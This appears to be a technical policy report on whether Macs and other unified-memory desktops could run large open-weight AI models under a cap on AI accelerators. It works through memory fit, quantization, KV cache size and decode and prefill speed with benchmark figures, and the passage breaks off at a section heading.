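# Macs and Other Unified-Memory Computers as AI Inference Hardware Under a Cap on AI Chips

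## What unified-memory computers are and why a cap on AI chips may miss them

In a unified-memory computer, the central processor and graphics processor directly use the same pool of memory. Every Mac with an Apple-designed chip works this way. The most important Mac for AI is the Mac Studio, a desktop less than four inches tall that Apple offers with up to 512 gigabytes (GB) of memory. That is enough to hold AI models that otherwise need several data-center chips.

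People who want to limit AI by limiting its hardware usually target AI accelerators, which are chips built mainly for AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. If governments agreed on a cap, meaning a binding limit on how many accelerators anyone may make, sell or hold, it would probably not cover consumer computers. One person can already run many capable models on a consumer computer at home. It is far less clear whether all these machines together could do enough AI work to matter, compared with the capped chips.

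### What running a model asks of a computer

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, which happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question or gives an AI agent a task.

Some developers keep their models' parameters private and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Barring theft, these are the only models that the owner of a Mac Studio can run on it. The usefulness of consumer machines under a cap could therefore depend on which models developers have released, though developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

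Models read and write text in tokens, which are often a short word or part of one. They do this in two phases. During prefill, the model reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process many at once and use each parameter it fetches from memory for many tokens. The chip's arithmetic speed usually limits this phase. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for every token and does little arithmetic with each. When the machine serves a single user, memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can read from its memory, usually limits decode.

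A user notices prefill as the wait before the first word and decode as the pace of the words after it. The balance between them varies with the task. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nine programs for running models on Macs, describes AI agents' requests as having long contexts and short replies, which makes prefill a large part of the work. It also notes that a single coding agent can send 4 to 16 requests at once.

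Either phase can run at a useful speed only if the parameters fit in memory that the graphics processor can reach quickly. Unified memory helps meet this requirement.

### Two pools of memory or one

A desktop PC with a separate graphics card has two memories. The central processor uses main memory, which is large and comparatively slow. The graphics processor does most of the AI work because it can do thousands of calculations at once. It has its own memory on the card, which is fast, expensive and small. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *Unified memory* (2021), an explainer for Mac users, this arrangement lets an owner replace the card or add main memory separately, and lets a card that needs little memory use the fast kind. The drawback is that data has to travel between the two memories.

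The delay from copying data to a graphics card is tolerable for many uses, but it is close to disqualifying for a large language model that doesn't fit in the card's memory. Nvidia's top consumer card of 2025, the GeForce RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory. If a model's parameters take up 200 GB, 168 GB of them must stay in main memory. The link to the card carries about 64 GB a second, so if the model uses all of its parameters for each token, the transfer alone would take more than two and a half seconds per token. The central processor can do part of the calculation instead, but that is slow too.

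In a unified-memory machine, data stays in one place and each part of the chip reads it there. Apple puts the memory in the same package as the processor to keep the path between them short. This means buyers cannot add memory later.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model on a Mac competes for memory with the browser and the operating system, so a 512 GB machine does not offer a model the full 512 GB. This competition can slow the model abruptly. In one of their tests, a 32 GB Mac took 2.5 times as long to process three prompts together as to process them one after another, and it gave no error message. A 64 GB Mac processed the same prompts together with almost no slowdown.

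Unified-memory desktops use a low-power type of memory, while many data-center accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which is much faster and more expensive. The desktops have a large amount of moderately fast memory, more than the accelerators have.

Other companies now sell unified-memory hardware too. AMD's Ryzen AI Max processors, released in 2025 for laptops and small desktops, have a graphics processor that shares a pool of up to 128 GB of memory with the CPU. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that went on sale the same year, also has 128 GB and runs CUDA, the standard software on Nvidia's data-center chips.

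### Why Apple built its chips this way

Apple adopted unified memory for reasons that had little to do with language models. When it introduced the M1, its first chip designed for the Mac, Apple (2020) explained that a single pool of memory let every part of the chip use the same data without copying it, which improved performance and saved power. The approach came from the iPhone, where battery life constrains the design. *Apple Silicon's bet on on-device AI hasn't moved* gives the same history in tbreak's report on a 2026 briefing by Doug Brooks, Apple's senior product manager for its chips. Brooks recalled older computers spending time "copying data back and forth", and by the reporter's account Apple recognized the advantage for AI only after the fact. Brooks has an incentive to present Apple as far-sighted, so the concession is fairly credible.

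Apple introduced very large pools of unified memory in 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and justified them mainly as a benefit for graphics. In its announcement of the M1 Ultra chip, Apple (2022) mentioned extreme 3D geometry and the rendering of massive scenes. In its announcement of the first Mac Studio, Apple (2022) said the computer would benefit musicians, 3D artists, app developers, photographers and videographers.

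The machine's usefulness for AI is at least partly deliberate. Apple's M1 announcement also described the whole chip as designed to excel at machine learning. But the examples it gave were video analysis, voice recognition and image processing, which small models can handle. Apple does not seem to have planned for a model that fills hundreds of gigabytes.

By 2026 Apple was promoting these computers for AI. It introduced the current Mac Studio as "the ultimate desktop for on-device AI" (Apple 2026), and it added circuits for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, to the graphics processor in its M5 chips. Brooks spoke of "incredible demand" for the Mac mini and Mac Studio as machines that run AI agents around the clock, according to MacRumors' *Apple Silicon Exec Explains Mac Mini AI Demand and On-Device Future* (2026). Apple has an interest in saying so, but there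 is other evidence of use. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of Mac installations a year of three popular programs for running models locally, and 1.45 million downloads a month of a fourth that works only on Apple's chips. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems make many of them. Even so, a regulator who exempted these computers as tools for video editors would be relying on an outdated description from 2022.

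### From 128 GB to 512 GB

The machines with the most memory use Apple's "Ultra" chips. Each joins two "Max" chips so closely that software treats them as one. The table gives the largest memory Apple announced for each Ultra chip.

| Announced | Chip | Maximum memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | M1 Ultra | 128 GB | 800 GB/s |
| 5 June 2023 | M2 Ultra | 192 GB | 800 GB/s |
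| 5 March 2025 | M3 Ultra | 512 GB | over 800 GB/s |
| 25 August 2026 | M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s |
| 25 August 2026 | M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s |

Apple pointed out that even the first of these had more memory than the most powerful workstation graphics card of early 2022, which had 48 GB. With the M2 Ultra, Apple (2023) began to advertise the memory partly for AI, claiming that the chip could train models too large for the best separate graphics card.

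The M3 Ultra was the larger step. Apple (2025) advertised it as able to run models of more than 600 billion parameters entirely in memory. For a model of that size, 512 GB of memory leaves less than seven bits per parameter. Developers usually publish parameters at 8 or 16 bits, so the claim assumes a compressed copy of the model. Running such a model without further compression took two machines. Gruber (2025), a writer who covers Apple, reported that Alex Cheema, the founder of EXO Labs, had linked two 512 GB Mac Studios within a day and was running the full version of DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese open-weight model. The hardware cost over $20,000, and Gruber knew of no other way to do it for close to that price. Apple had supplied the machines, and Cheema's business is running models on local computers, so the demonstration was partly a showcase. It established that the model fits and runs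 on the two machines, but not that they could replace a data-center server.

Apple then withdrew the 512 GB option in March 2026 during a global memory shortage, which left 256 GB as the maximum, with waits into May, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage* (2026). Apple restored the option with the M5 generation. Its *Mac Studio* page said the new machines would be available from 22 September, but the 512 GB configuration took longer. Miller (2026), in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, reported on 28 October that buyers could now order it from $22,299, for delivery in late November to early December. That is roughly the price of two 512 GB Mac Studios in March 2025. It is also $15,500 more than the same machine with 96 GB, or about $37 for each added gigabyte.

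The M5 Ultra has the same maximum memory as the M3 Ultra but is faster. Its bandwidth is 50 percent higher, and Apple (2026) put its peak graphics-processor computing power for AI at up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's.

### What a cap would count

A cap could apply at several points. A limit on production would slow the growth of the world's stock of accelerators but leave existing chips in place, while a limit on holdings would also cover existing chips. Either limit would require a definition of which chips count.

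Most proposals to cap AI chips target specialized data-center chips, for practical reasons. Developers train the largest models on these chips, and AI companies use them to serve most of their customers. Only a handful of firms design competitive ones, and even fewer can manufacture them. Buyers order them by the thousand and install them in buildings with conspicuous power supplies, so an inspector may be able to find and count them. Consumer computers go to millions of owners, most of whom want them for something other than AI. Covering these computers would be intrusive and expensive, and would achieve little if they can do only a small share of AI work.

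Whether a rule covers the Mac Studio depends on how the rule defines a covered chip. A definition based on purpose would exclude the machine, since Apple sells it as a desktop computer. A definition that required high-bandwidth memory would also exclude it, as would a threshold for arithmetic speed set near the level of an H100. A threshold for memory capacity would include it, but would also include ordinary servers, many of which have more than 512 GB of main memory and are poor at AI work.

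The usual unit for comparing such different machines is the H100-equivalent, which expresses an amount of hardware as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superhuman AI, sets its limits in this unit. A figure in H100-equivalents means little without a stated measure, so the comparison below uses three measures to compare one M5 Ultra Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory to the server version of the H100.

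| Measure | M5 Ultra | H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 512 GB | 80 GB | 6.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 0.36 |
| Peak arithmetic | about 125 to 204 teraflops (estimate) | about 990 teraflops | 0.13 to 0.21 |

The arithmetic figure for the Mac is a rough estimate based on Apple's ratios. Apple rated the M1's graphics processor at 2.6 teraflops, or trillion operations a second, and described the M1 Ultra's as eight times the size, which gives 20.8 teraflops. Apple published two figures on the same day for the M5 Ultra's gain over the M1 Ultra, "over 6x" in one announcement and 9.8 times in another. Multiplying 20.8 by each gives the range in the table. Apple does not state the number format behind these ratios, so the estimate could be considerably off.

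The estimated number of H100-equivalents varies by a factor of up to about 50 depending on the measure. A hundred thousand of these machines would be 640,000 H100-equivalents by memory capacity and about 13,000 by the low estimate of arithmetic speed. Capacity determines which models a machine can run, but it is a very poor guide to how many tokens the machine can produce. Bandwidth is a better guide when each machine generates answers for one user. Arithmetic speed, where the Mac is weakest, matters more for reading long prompts or serving many people from one chip.

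## Working out whether a model fits in memory

A model fits on a machine if its parameters, its KV cache and everything else the machine is running take up less than the available memory. The KV cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, and it grows as the text gets longer. The parameters usually take the most space, and their size is simple to calculate:

memory for parameters (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

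The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 GB at 16 bits each, 100 GB at 8 bits and 50 GB at 4 bits. The computer must also have room for the KV cache, a few gigabytes of working memory for the program that runs the model, and whatever macOS and other open programs need.

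### How much memory the graphics processor can use

By default, macOS lets the graphics processor use only part of the unified memory. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (Benazir and Lin, 2025) puts the usable share at about 75 percent on an M2 Ultra Mac Studio, or 144 GB of 192 GB. On a 512 GB machine, the same share would be 384 GB.

Zhang and colleagues note that Apple's graphics software recommends this memory limit but does not enforce it. Some programs base their memory use on the recommendation, while at least one lets its KV cache keep growing. An owner can also raise the limit with a system command. Raising it to 90 percent of memory on a 512 GB machine leaves 51 GB for macOS and other programs, which is ample if the machine only runs a model. On a 36 GB machine, it would leave less than 4 GB.

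Apple sells the current Mac Studio with 36, 48, 64, 96, 128, 256 or 512 GB of memory. A model slightly too large for the 128 or 256 GB version needs one with twice the memory.

### How quantization shrinks a model

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits by rounding it. The most common method on Macs works on small blocks of parameters:

1. The program divides the parameters into blocks of, say, 32.
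2. In each block it finds the value farthest from zero and chooses a scale that maps the block's range onto the available integers. Four bits can represent 16 integers, for example −8 to 7.
3. It divides each parameter by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and stores the integers and the scale.
4. When the model runs, the program multiplies each integer by the scale to recover an approximate value.

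Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.7 and another is 0.234. At 4 bits the scale is 0.1, so the program stores 0.234 as 2 and recovers 0.2. At 8 bits the scale is about 0.0055, and the program recovers 0.231. At 2 bits only four integers are available, the scale is 0.7, and 0.234 is rounded to zero.

A "4-bit" format takes about 4.5 bits per parameter because it also stores a scale for each block of parameters. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 parameters adds half a bit to each. Some formats also store an offset for each block, which helps when the block's values are not centered on zero. A block of 64 parameters with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset also takes 4.5 bits per parameter.

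Real files are often larger than estimated, because many formats keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (Popular AI, 2026), a buying guide, lists file sizes for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters. The 16-bit file is 53.8 GB, the 8-bit file is 28.6 GB, and two 4-bit files are 19 GB and 16.1 GB. These sizes work out to 8.5 bits per parameter for the 8-bit file, and 5.6 and 4.8 for the 4-bit files. The overhead is proportionally greater in smaller formats. By Benazir and Lin's figures, 2-bit quantization makes a 405-billion-parameter Llama model 11 times smaller than its 32-bit version, not 16 times, which implies about 2.9 bits per parameter. An estimate at 4.5 bits is therefore a little low, and the actual file size is better evidence where a file exists.

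### What quantization costs in quality

The rounding error grows quickly as the number of bits falls. In the example above, the largest error is half the scale, or about 0.003 at 8 bits, 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.35 at 2 bits. Errors across billions of parameters partly cancel out, so these figures do not translate directly into wrong answers. As a rule of thumb, an 8-bit copy performs almost as well as the original, a good 4-bit copy loses a little, and the losses can become serious at 3 bits and below. The threshold varies with the model, the method and the task, so a heavily compressed model is worth testing on the work it will do.

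There is good evidence that 4 bits can be enough when the developer plans for it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with 4-bit parameters. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* reported that it led the open models in independent tests at the time. This is weaker evidence about models that other people compress after release, as is usual on a Mac.

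Errors in importing a model can make a local copy perform badly, and they are easy to confuse with the effects of quantization. In an early run of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that about 92 percent of a model's answers on a classification task were unusable. They traced the failure to a program that had imported the model without the markers separating one speaker's turn from the next.

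### Why mixture-of-experts models suit these machines

In a dense model, every parameter helps produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. The other experts still have to stay in memory because the model may use them for the next token, and loading them from the storage drive would take too long.

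The total number of parameters therefore determines whether the model fits in memory, while the number of active parameters determines how much the chip has to read for each token. Benazir and Lin's statement that the design reduces memory overhead applies only to the amount read, not to the amount stored.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, has 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. At 4.5 bits per parameter it takes up 311 GB, but the chip reads only about 9 GB of parameters per token. Qwen3.8-27B is dense, so the chip has to read all 15 GB of it for each token, even though it is only a twentieth of the size.

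This favors a computer with a lot of moderately fast memory. An H100 could read those 9 GB almost three times as fast as an M5 Ultra, but it would take four H100s to hold the model's parameters, with only 9 GB left over in total. The computer's advantage shrinks when it serves many requests together, because different requests use different experts.

### Two worked examples

DeepSeek R1, the model that needed two Mac Studios in the 2025 demonstration, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek published it mostly at 8 bits, so it takes about 671 GB. At 4.5 bits, it takes 671 × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 377 GB, which fits in 512 GB and is just under the default limit of 384 GB.

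R1's design keeps its KV cache small, at about 70 kilobytes (KB) per token, but a context of 128,000 tokens still adds 9 GB. That brings the total to 386 GB, slightly over the default limit. Raising the limit to 90 percent would leave about 75 GB free. The actual room is a little larger than these figures suggest, because computer makers measure memory in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than the decimal ones used here for model files.

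A model with one trillion parameters stored at 4.5 bits each needs 1,000 × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 563 GB. That is more than 512 GB, even counted in binary gigabytes, so no setting will make it fit. Pandaily reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of this size, takes about 594 GB. Fitting a trillion parameters into 90 percent of a 512 GB machine's memory would require storing each one in less than 3.7 bits, even with no memory set aside for the KV cache.

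### How a long context changes the answer

For every token, the KV cache stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in each layer that uses full attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Each layer's keys and values are divided among several "heads", so the size of the cache is:

bytes per token = 2 × full-attention layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

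Popular AI calculates the size of the KV cache for Qwen3.8-27B. The model has 64 layers but uses full attention in only 16 of them, with 4 KV heads of 256 numbers each. At two bytes per number, storing both keys and values takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KB per token. That is 1 GB for 16,000 tokens and 16 GB for the model's maximum of 262,000, about as much as the smaller 4-bit file.

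Older designs use more cache per token. Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model from Meta, has 80 full-attention layers with 8 KV heads of 128 numbers, which comes to 320 KB per token. Its parameters take 39 GB at 4.5 bits, so a 64 GB Mac Studio can hold them within its default limit of 48 GB, with room for about 26,000 tokens of context. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, the cache alone takes 43 GB. That brings the total to 82 GB, which requires a 128 GB machine at the default limit.

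Running several requests at once multiplies the memory needed for the cache. If a coding agent sends 16 requests of 32,000 tokens each to Qwen3.8-27B, their caches need about 32 GB in total, or less if the requests can share the cache for text they have in common. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves this but may reduce output quality.

Developers are also changing their models to handle long contexts more efficiently. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) credits Kimi K3's mixture of attention types with making very long texts more economical to process. Many of the leading open models now accept up to a million tokens, but a machine that can hold a model's parameters may not have enough memory left for a context that long.

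### What happens when a model does not fit

When a Mac runs short of memory, macOS compresses some of the data in memory and can move some to the storage drive, which is called swapping. Both take time, especially swapping, because the drive is far slower than memory.

Memory compression caused the silent 2.5-fold slowdown in Zhang and colleagues' test. The program padded three prompts of 30,000, 5,000 and 10 tokens to the same length, so about 35,000 tokens of text took up the space of 90,000. macOS started compressing the KV cache and had to decompress and recompress it for every new token.

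Running out of memory can also make a request fail or crash the program. A program can avoid this by limiting the context, but it may then reject a long prompt or drop part of it, so the model answers without seeing the whole text. Three of the programs in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had default limits below the length of the longest test prompts, which were only about 8,900 tokens. A claim that a model runs on a Mac therefore tells a reader little unless it includes the context length.

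### The leading open-weight models of late 2026

The table applies the calculation to large open-weight models available in November 2026. The parameter counts and scores come from *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The score is the firm's Progress Index, which estimates general ability from many tests. The sizes and machines are estimates that assume 4.5 bits per parameter and either 75 or 90 percent of memory available, and they exclude the KV cache.

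| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size | Mac Studios needed at 75% | Mac Studios needed at 90% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,575 GB | five of 512 GB | four of 512 GB | 341 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,350 GB | four of 512 GB | three of 512 GB | 318 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 563 GB | two of 512 GB | two of 512 GB | 321 |
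| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 435 GB | two of 512 GB | one of 512 GB | 327 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 424 GB | two of 512 GB | one of 512 GB | 323 |
| Step 5 Preview | 600 billion | 27 billion | 338 GB | one of 512 GB | one of 512 GB | 318 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 315 GB | one of 512 GB | one of 512 GB | 322 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 311 GB | one of 512 GB | one of 512 GB | 324 |
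| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | 241 GB | one of 512 GB | one of 512 GB | 318 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 180 GB | one of 256 GB | one of 256 GB | 319 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | 101 GB | one of 256 GB | one of 128 GB | 320 |

One Mac Studio can hold eight of the eleven models, but not the best. The largest open models no longer fit, because they have grown while the Mac Studio's maximum memory has stayed at 512 GB. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6, one of the three strongest open models, had one trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion in July.

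How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026 and compares the difference in ability to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer in two later tests of specific skills, at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for cybersecurity.

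*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. Analysts should be cautious about Kimi K3.1 Pro's results for a similar reason. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. That was less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But it came only 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions.

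The lag is longer for models that fit on one Mac. Artificial Analysis' *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교*, the Korean version of its open-model comparison, scores models on a different scale, the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, while Tencent Hy4, the best model that fits on one 512 GB machine, scores 35. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a 36 GB machine, scores 20. On an earlier version of the index, the two best closed models each scored 53, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which fits in 256 GB, scored 42. The two versions use different tests, so their scores are not comparable.

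Epoch AI's cybersecurity result is the most direct evidence on timing, because the best open model in that test was GLM-5.3, which one 512 GB machine can hold if the owner raises the limit. In August 2025, Epoch AI also found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Together these findings suggest that the best model a single large Mac can hold is six months to a year behind the best closed models. This estimate is rough and assumes that 4-bit copies perform about as well as the originals the testers used.

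## Predicting and measuring the speed of one machine

A model that fits on a machine may still run too slowly to be useful. Two formulas, one for prefill and one for decode, estimate the speed for a single user from just the model's active parameter count, the prompt length and two figures for the chip. Real machines often generate text at only half to three quarters of the speed the decode formula gives, so analysts need to discount its estimate.

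### How fast a machine can write

During decode, the chip reads every active parameter once for each token. It cannot write tokens faster than its memory delivers those parameters, which sets a ceiling:

decode ceiling (tokens per second) = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At 4.5 bits each, those 37 billion parameters take up 37 × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 20.8 GB. The M3 Ultra reads 819 GB a second, so it can generate at most 819 ÷ 20.8, or about 39 tokens a second. The M5 Ultra reads 1,200 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 58.

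The chip's arithmetic speed hardly matters here. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 74 billion operations in total. Even at 39 tokens a second, that is 2.9 teraflops, a small fraction of what the M3 Ultra can do.

For each token, the machine also reads the KV cache, which adds little when the context is short. At the maximum context of Qwen3.8-27B, the cache takes about 17 GB, slightly more than the model's 15 GB of parameters at 4.5 bits per parameter. The M5 Ultra's maximum possible speed on that model therefore falls from about 79 tokens a second with an empty context to about 37 with a full one.

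### How long a machine takes to read a prompt

Arithmetic speed limits prefill, which requires the same two operations per active parameter for every token of the prompt:

prefill time (seconds) = 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens ÷ achieved operations per second

A 10,000-token prompt for DeepSeek R1 needs 2 × 37 billion × 10,000 = 740 trillion operations. If an M3 Ultra achieves 25 teraflops, the first word appears after about 30 seconds.

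The figure of 25 teraflops is an assumption, but a measurement on a smaller chip supports it. *BaseRT* (Rathnayaka, Waschkowski and Wesemann, 2026) reports the prompt-processing speed of an M4 Pro with 16 graphics cores running Llama 3.2 3B, a dense model with 3.2 billion parameters. The chip processed about 900 tokens a second, which works out to 5.8 teraflops. At the same rate per core, an M3 Ultra with the maximum 80 graphics cores would achieve 29 teraflops. Speed rarely rises in full proportion to the number of cores, so 25 is a reasonable round number.

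The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. For Llama 3.3 70B, this work adds about 9 percent to the rest at 10,000 tokens and equals the rest at about 107,000. It is much smaller in newer models that use full attention in only some layers.

The formula also underestimates the time needed to process short prompts on mixture-of-experts models. Different tokens use different experts, so even a prompt of a hundred tokens can make the chip read most of the model. Reading all 377 GB of DeepSeek R1 takes an M3 Ultra almost half a second, longer than the 0.3 seconds of arithmetic that the formula gives for such a prompt. With 10,000 tokens, the reading adds little to the total time.

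### Why measured speeds fall short of the ceiling

The table compares the decode ceiling with measured speeds for four kinds of model. The M4 Pro results come from Rathnayaka and colleagues, who ran each model in several programs. The others come from *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026), a study by the software company MacPaw. The ceilings are estimates that assume 4.5 or 8.5 bits per parameter for the compressed models. The ranges reflect different software.

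| Chip and bandwidth | Model | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Pro, 273 GB/s | Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 3.4 GB | 80 | 65–71 | 81–89% |
| M4 Pro, 273 GB/s | Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 1.8 GB | 151 | 102–117 | 68–78% |
| M4 Pro, 273 GB/s | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit | 1.9 GB | 147 | 81–84 | 55–57% |
| M4 Pro, 273 GB/s | Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 0.3 GB | 809 | 297–465 | 37–57% |
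| M2 Pro, 200 GB/s | Qwen3-4B, 16-bit | 8.0 GB | 25 | 21 | 84% |
| M3 Ultra, 819 GB/s | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 2.3 GB | 362 | 157–261 | 43–72% |

Machines come closest to the ceiling when each token requires reading a lot of data. Every token also takes some time that doesn't depend on the amount of data, such as the time spent starting each step of the calculation and waiting for the previous one to finish. This overhead is a small part of the total when the chip spends 40 milliseconds reading parameters, as the M2 Pro does in the table, but most of it when reading takes only one or two milliseconds.

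The second and third rows show that mixture-of-experts models lose further speed. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion per token, so the chip reads almost the same amount of data per token as for Llama 3.2 3B. The Qwen model still generates 21 to 28 percent fewer tokens a second, depending on the program, because the chip has to choose the experts and then work through many small pieces.

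Larger chips lose more memory bandwidth when each step has to wait for the previous one. Yemets and colleagues ran 24 multiplications of the kind that decode uses, first independently and then in a chain where each needed the previous result. Chaining reduced the achieved bandwidth by 7 percent on a basic M2, 33 percent on an M4 Pro, 40 percent on an M3 Ultra and 57 percent on an RTX 4090, a desktop Nvidia card. A wide chip needs a lot of work in progress to keep its memory busy, and a chain of small steps provides too little.

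For a large mixture-of-experts model on an Ultra chip, half the ceiling is a sensible planning figure. That gives about 20 tokens a second for DeepSeek R1 on an M3 Ultra and 29 on an M5 Ultra. For a large dense model, three quarters of the ceiling is closer. One check is HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review*, which reported six to seven tokens a second for the dense Llama 3.1 70B at 3 bits on small AI desktops. The ceiling at 273 GB/s is about 9. The reviewer thought nobody would enjoy using a model at the measured speed.

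### What the M5 chips changed

Apple calls the matrix-multiplication circuits in its M5 chips Neural Accelerators. The M5 Ultra, the first Ultra chip to have them, has up to 80, one in each graphics core. They speed up prefill, which consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. They speed up decode much less, because memory bandwidth limits its speed.

Apple's own figures fit this division. In tests from July 2026, the M5 Ultra processed prompts up to 4 times as fast as the M3 Ultra in LM Studio, a popular program for running models locally, although it has only 50% more memory bandwidth. The smaller M5 Max processed prompts up to 3.9 times as fast as the M4 Max.

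The larger figure is easy to apply to the wrong phase. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026), a running collection of reactions to the machine, quotes a projection by the technology writer Federico Viticci, based on Apple's announcement. His M3 Ultra generated about 35 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and he projected more than 120 from a fourfold gain. Scaling by the rise in bandwidth alone gives an estimate of 52.

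*M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review* (Viticci, 2026) compared a 256 GB M5 Ultra with a 512 GB M3 Ultra and a gaming PC over four days. In the results Tsai quotes, the M5 Ultra processed prompts about 2.5 times as fast as the M3 Ultra on average and generated responses about 70 percent faster. The gain in prompt processing is well below Apple's "up to" figure, which describes the best case. The gain in generation is somewhat more than bandwidth can explain. One likely reason is that the newer graphics cores also reduce the fixed overhead of each token. Another is that a side-by-side comparison of responses may include some of the time spent processing the prompt.

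Owners have since published results for large models. RigBase, a website that collects speeds from home computers, lists several for M5 Ultras with 256 GB:

- RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026) covers DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compressed to a 2-bit format and with part of the model on the storage drive. The machine read about 2,000 tokens a second and wrote between 28 and 114, over contexts of 1,000 to 195,000 tokens.
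- RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) covers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 6 bits. With 128,000 tokens of context, the machine wrote 96.5 tokens a second. It read about 4,100.
- RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 80-core 256GB (oMLX oQ4h + MTP)* (2026) covers Tencent's Hy4 Flash at 4 bits. The machine read about 2,600 tokens a second and wrote 52 to 56, with almost no slowdown between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens of context.

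Individual owners made these measurements, and RigBase checked them against the original reports but did not repeat them. They can still be used to test the prefill formula. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 16 billion active parameters, so processing 2,000 tokens a second requires 2 × 16 billion × 2,000 = 64 teraflops. The same calculation for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 6 billion active parameters, gives 49 teraflops. Multiplying the 25 teraflops assumed for the M3 Ultra by Viticci's factor of 2.5 gives about 62, which is in the same range.

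At 62 teraflops, an M5 Ultra reads the 10,000-token prompt for DeepSeek R1 in 12 seconds, compared with 30 on the M3 Ultra. If the model then writes 500 tokens at half the ceiling, the M3 Ultra takes another 25 seconds and the M5 Ultra another 17. The whole request takes about 55 seconds on the M3 Ultra and 29 on the M5 Ultra. A longer prompt or shorter answer would increase the M5 Ultra's advantage, so AI agents, with their long contexts and short replies, should gain more than chatbots.

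The accelerators help only if the software uses them. Soon after buying a laptop with an M5 Max, the blogger SomeOddCodeGuy, in *A New Toy*, measured 1,453 tokens a second of prefill with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. That is under 9 teraflops. The blogger ran the model in llama.cpp and believed that the program did not yet take full advantage of the new hardware. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) reported up to 1,239 tokens a second on the same chip with a much larger model, of 122 billion parameters. Early tests of an M5 machine may therefore understate its speed.

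### Macs compared with other desktop hardware

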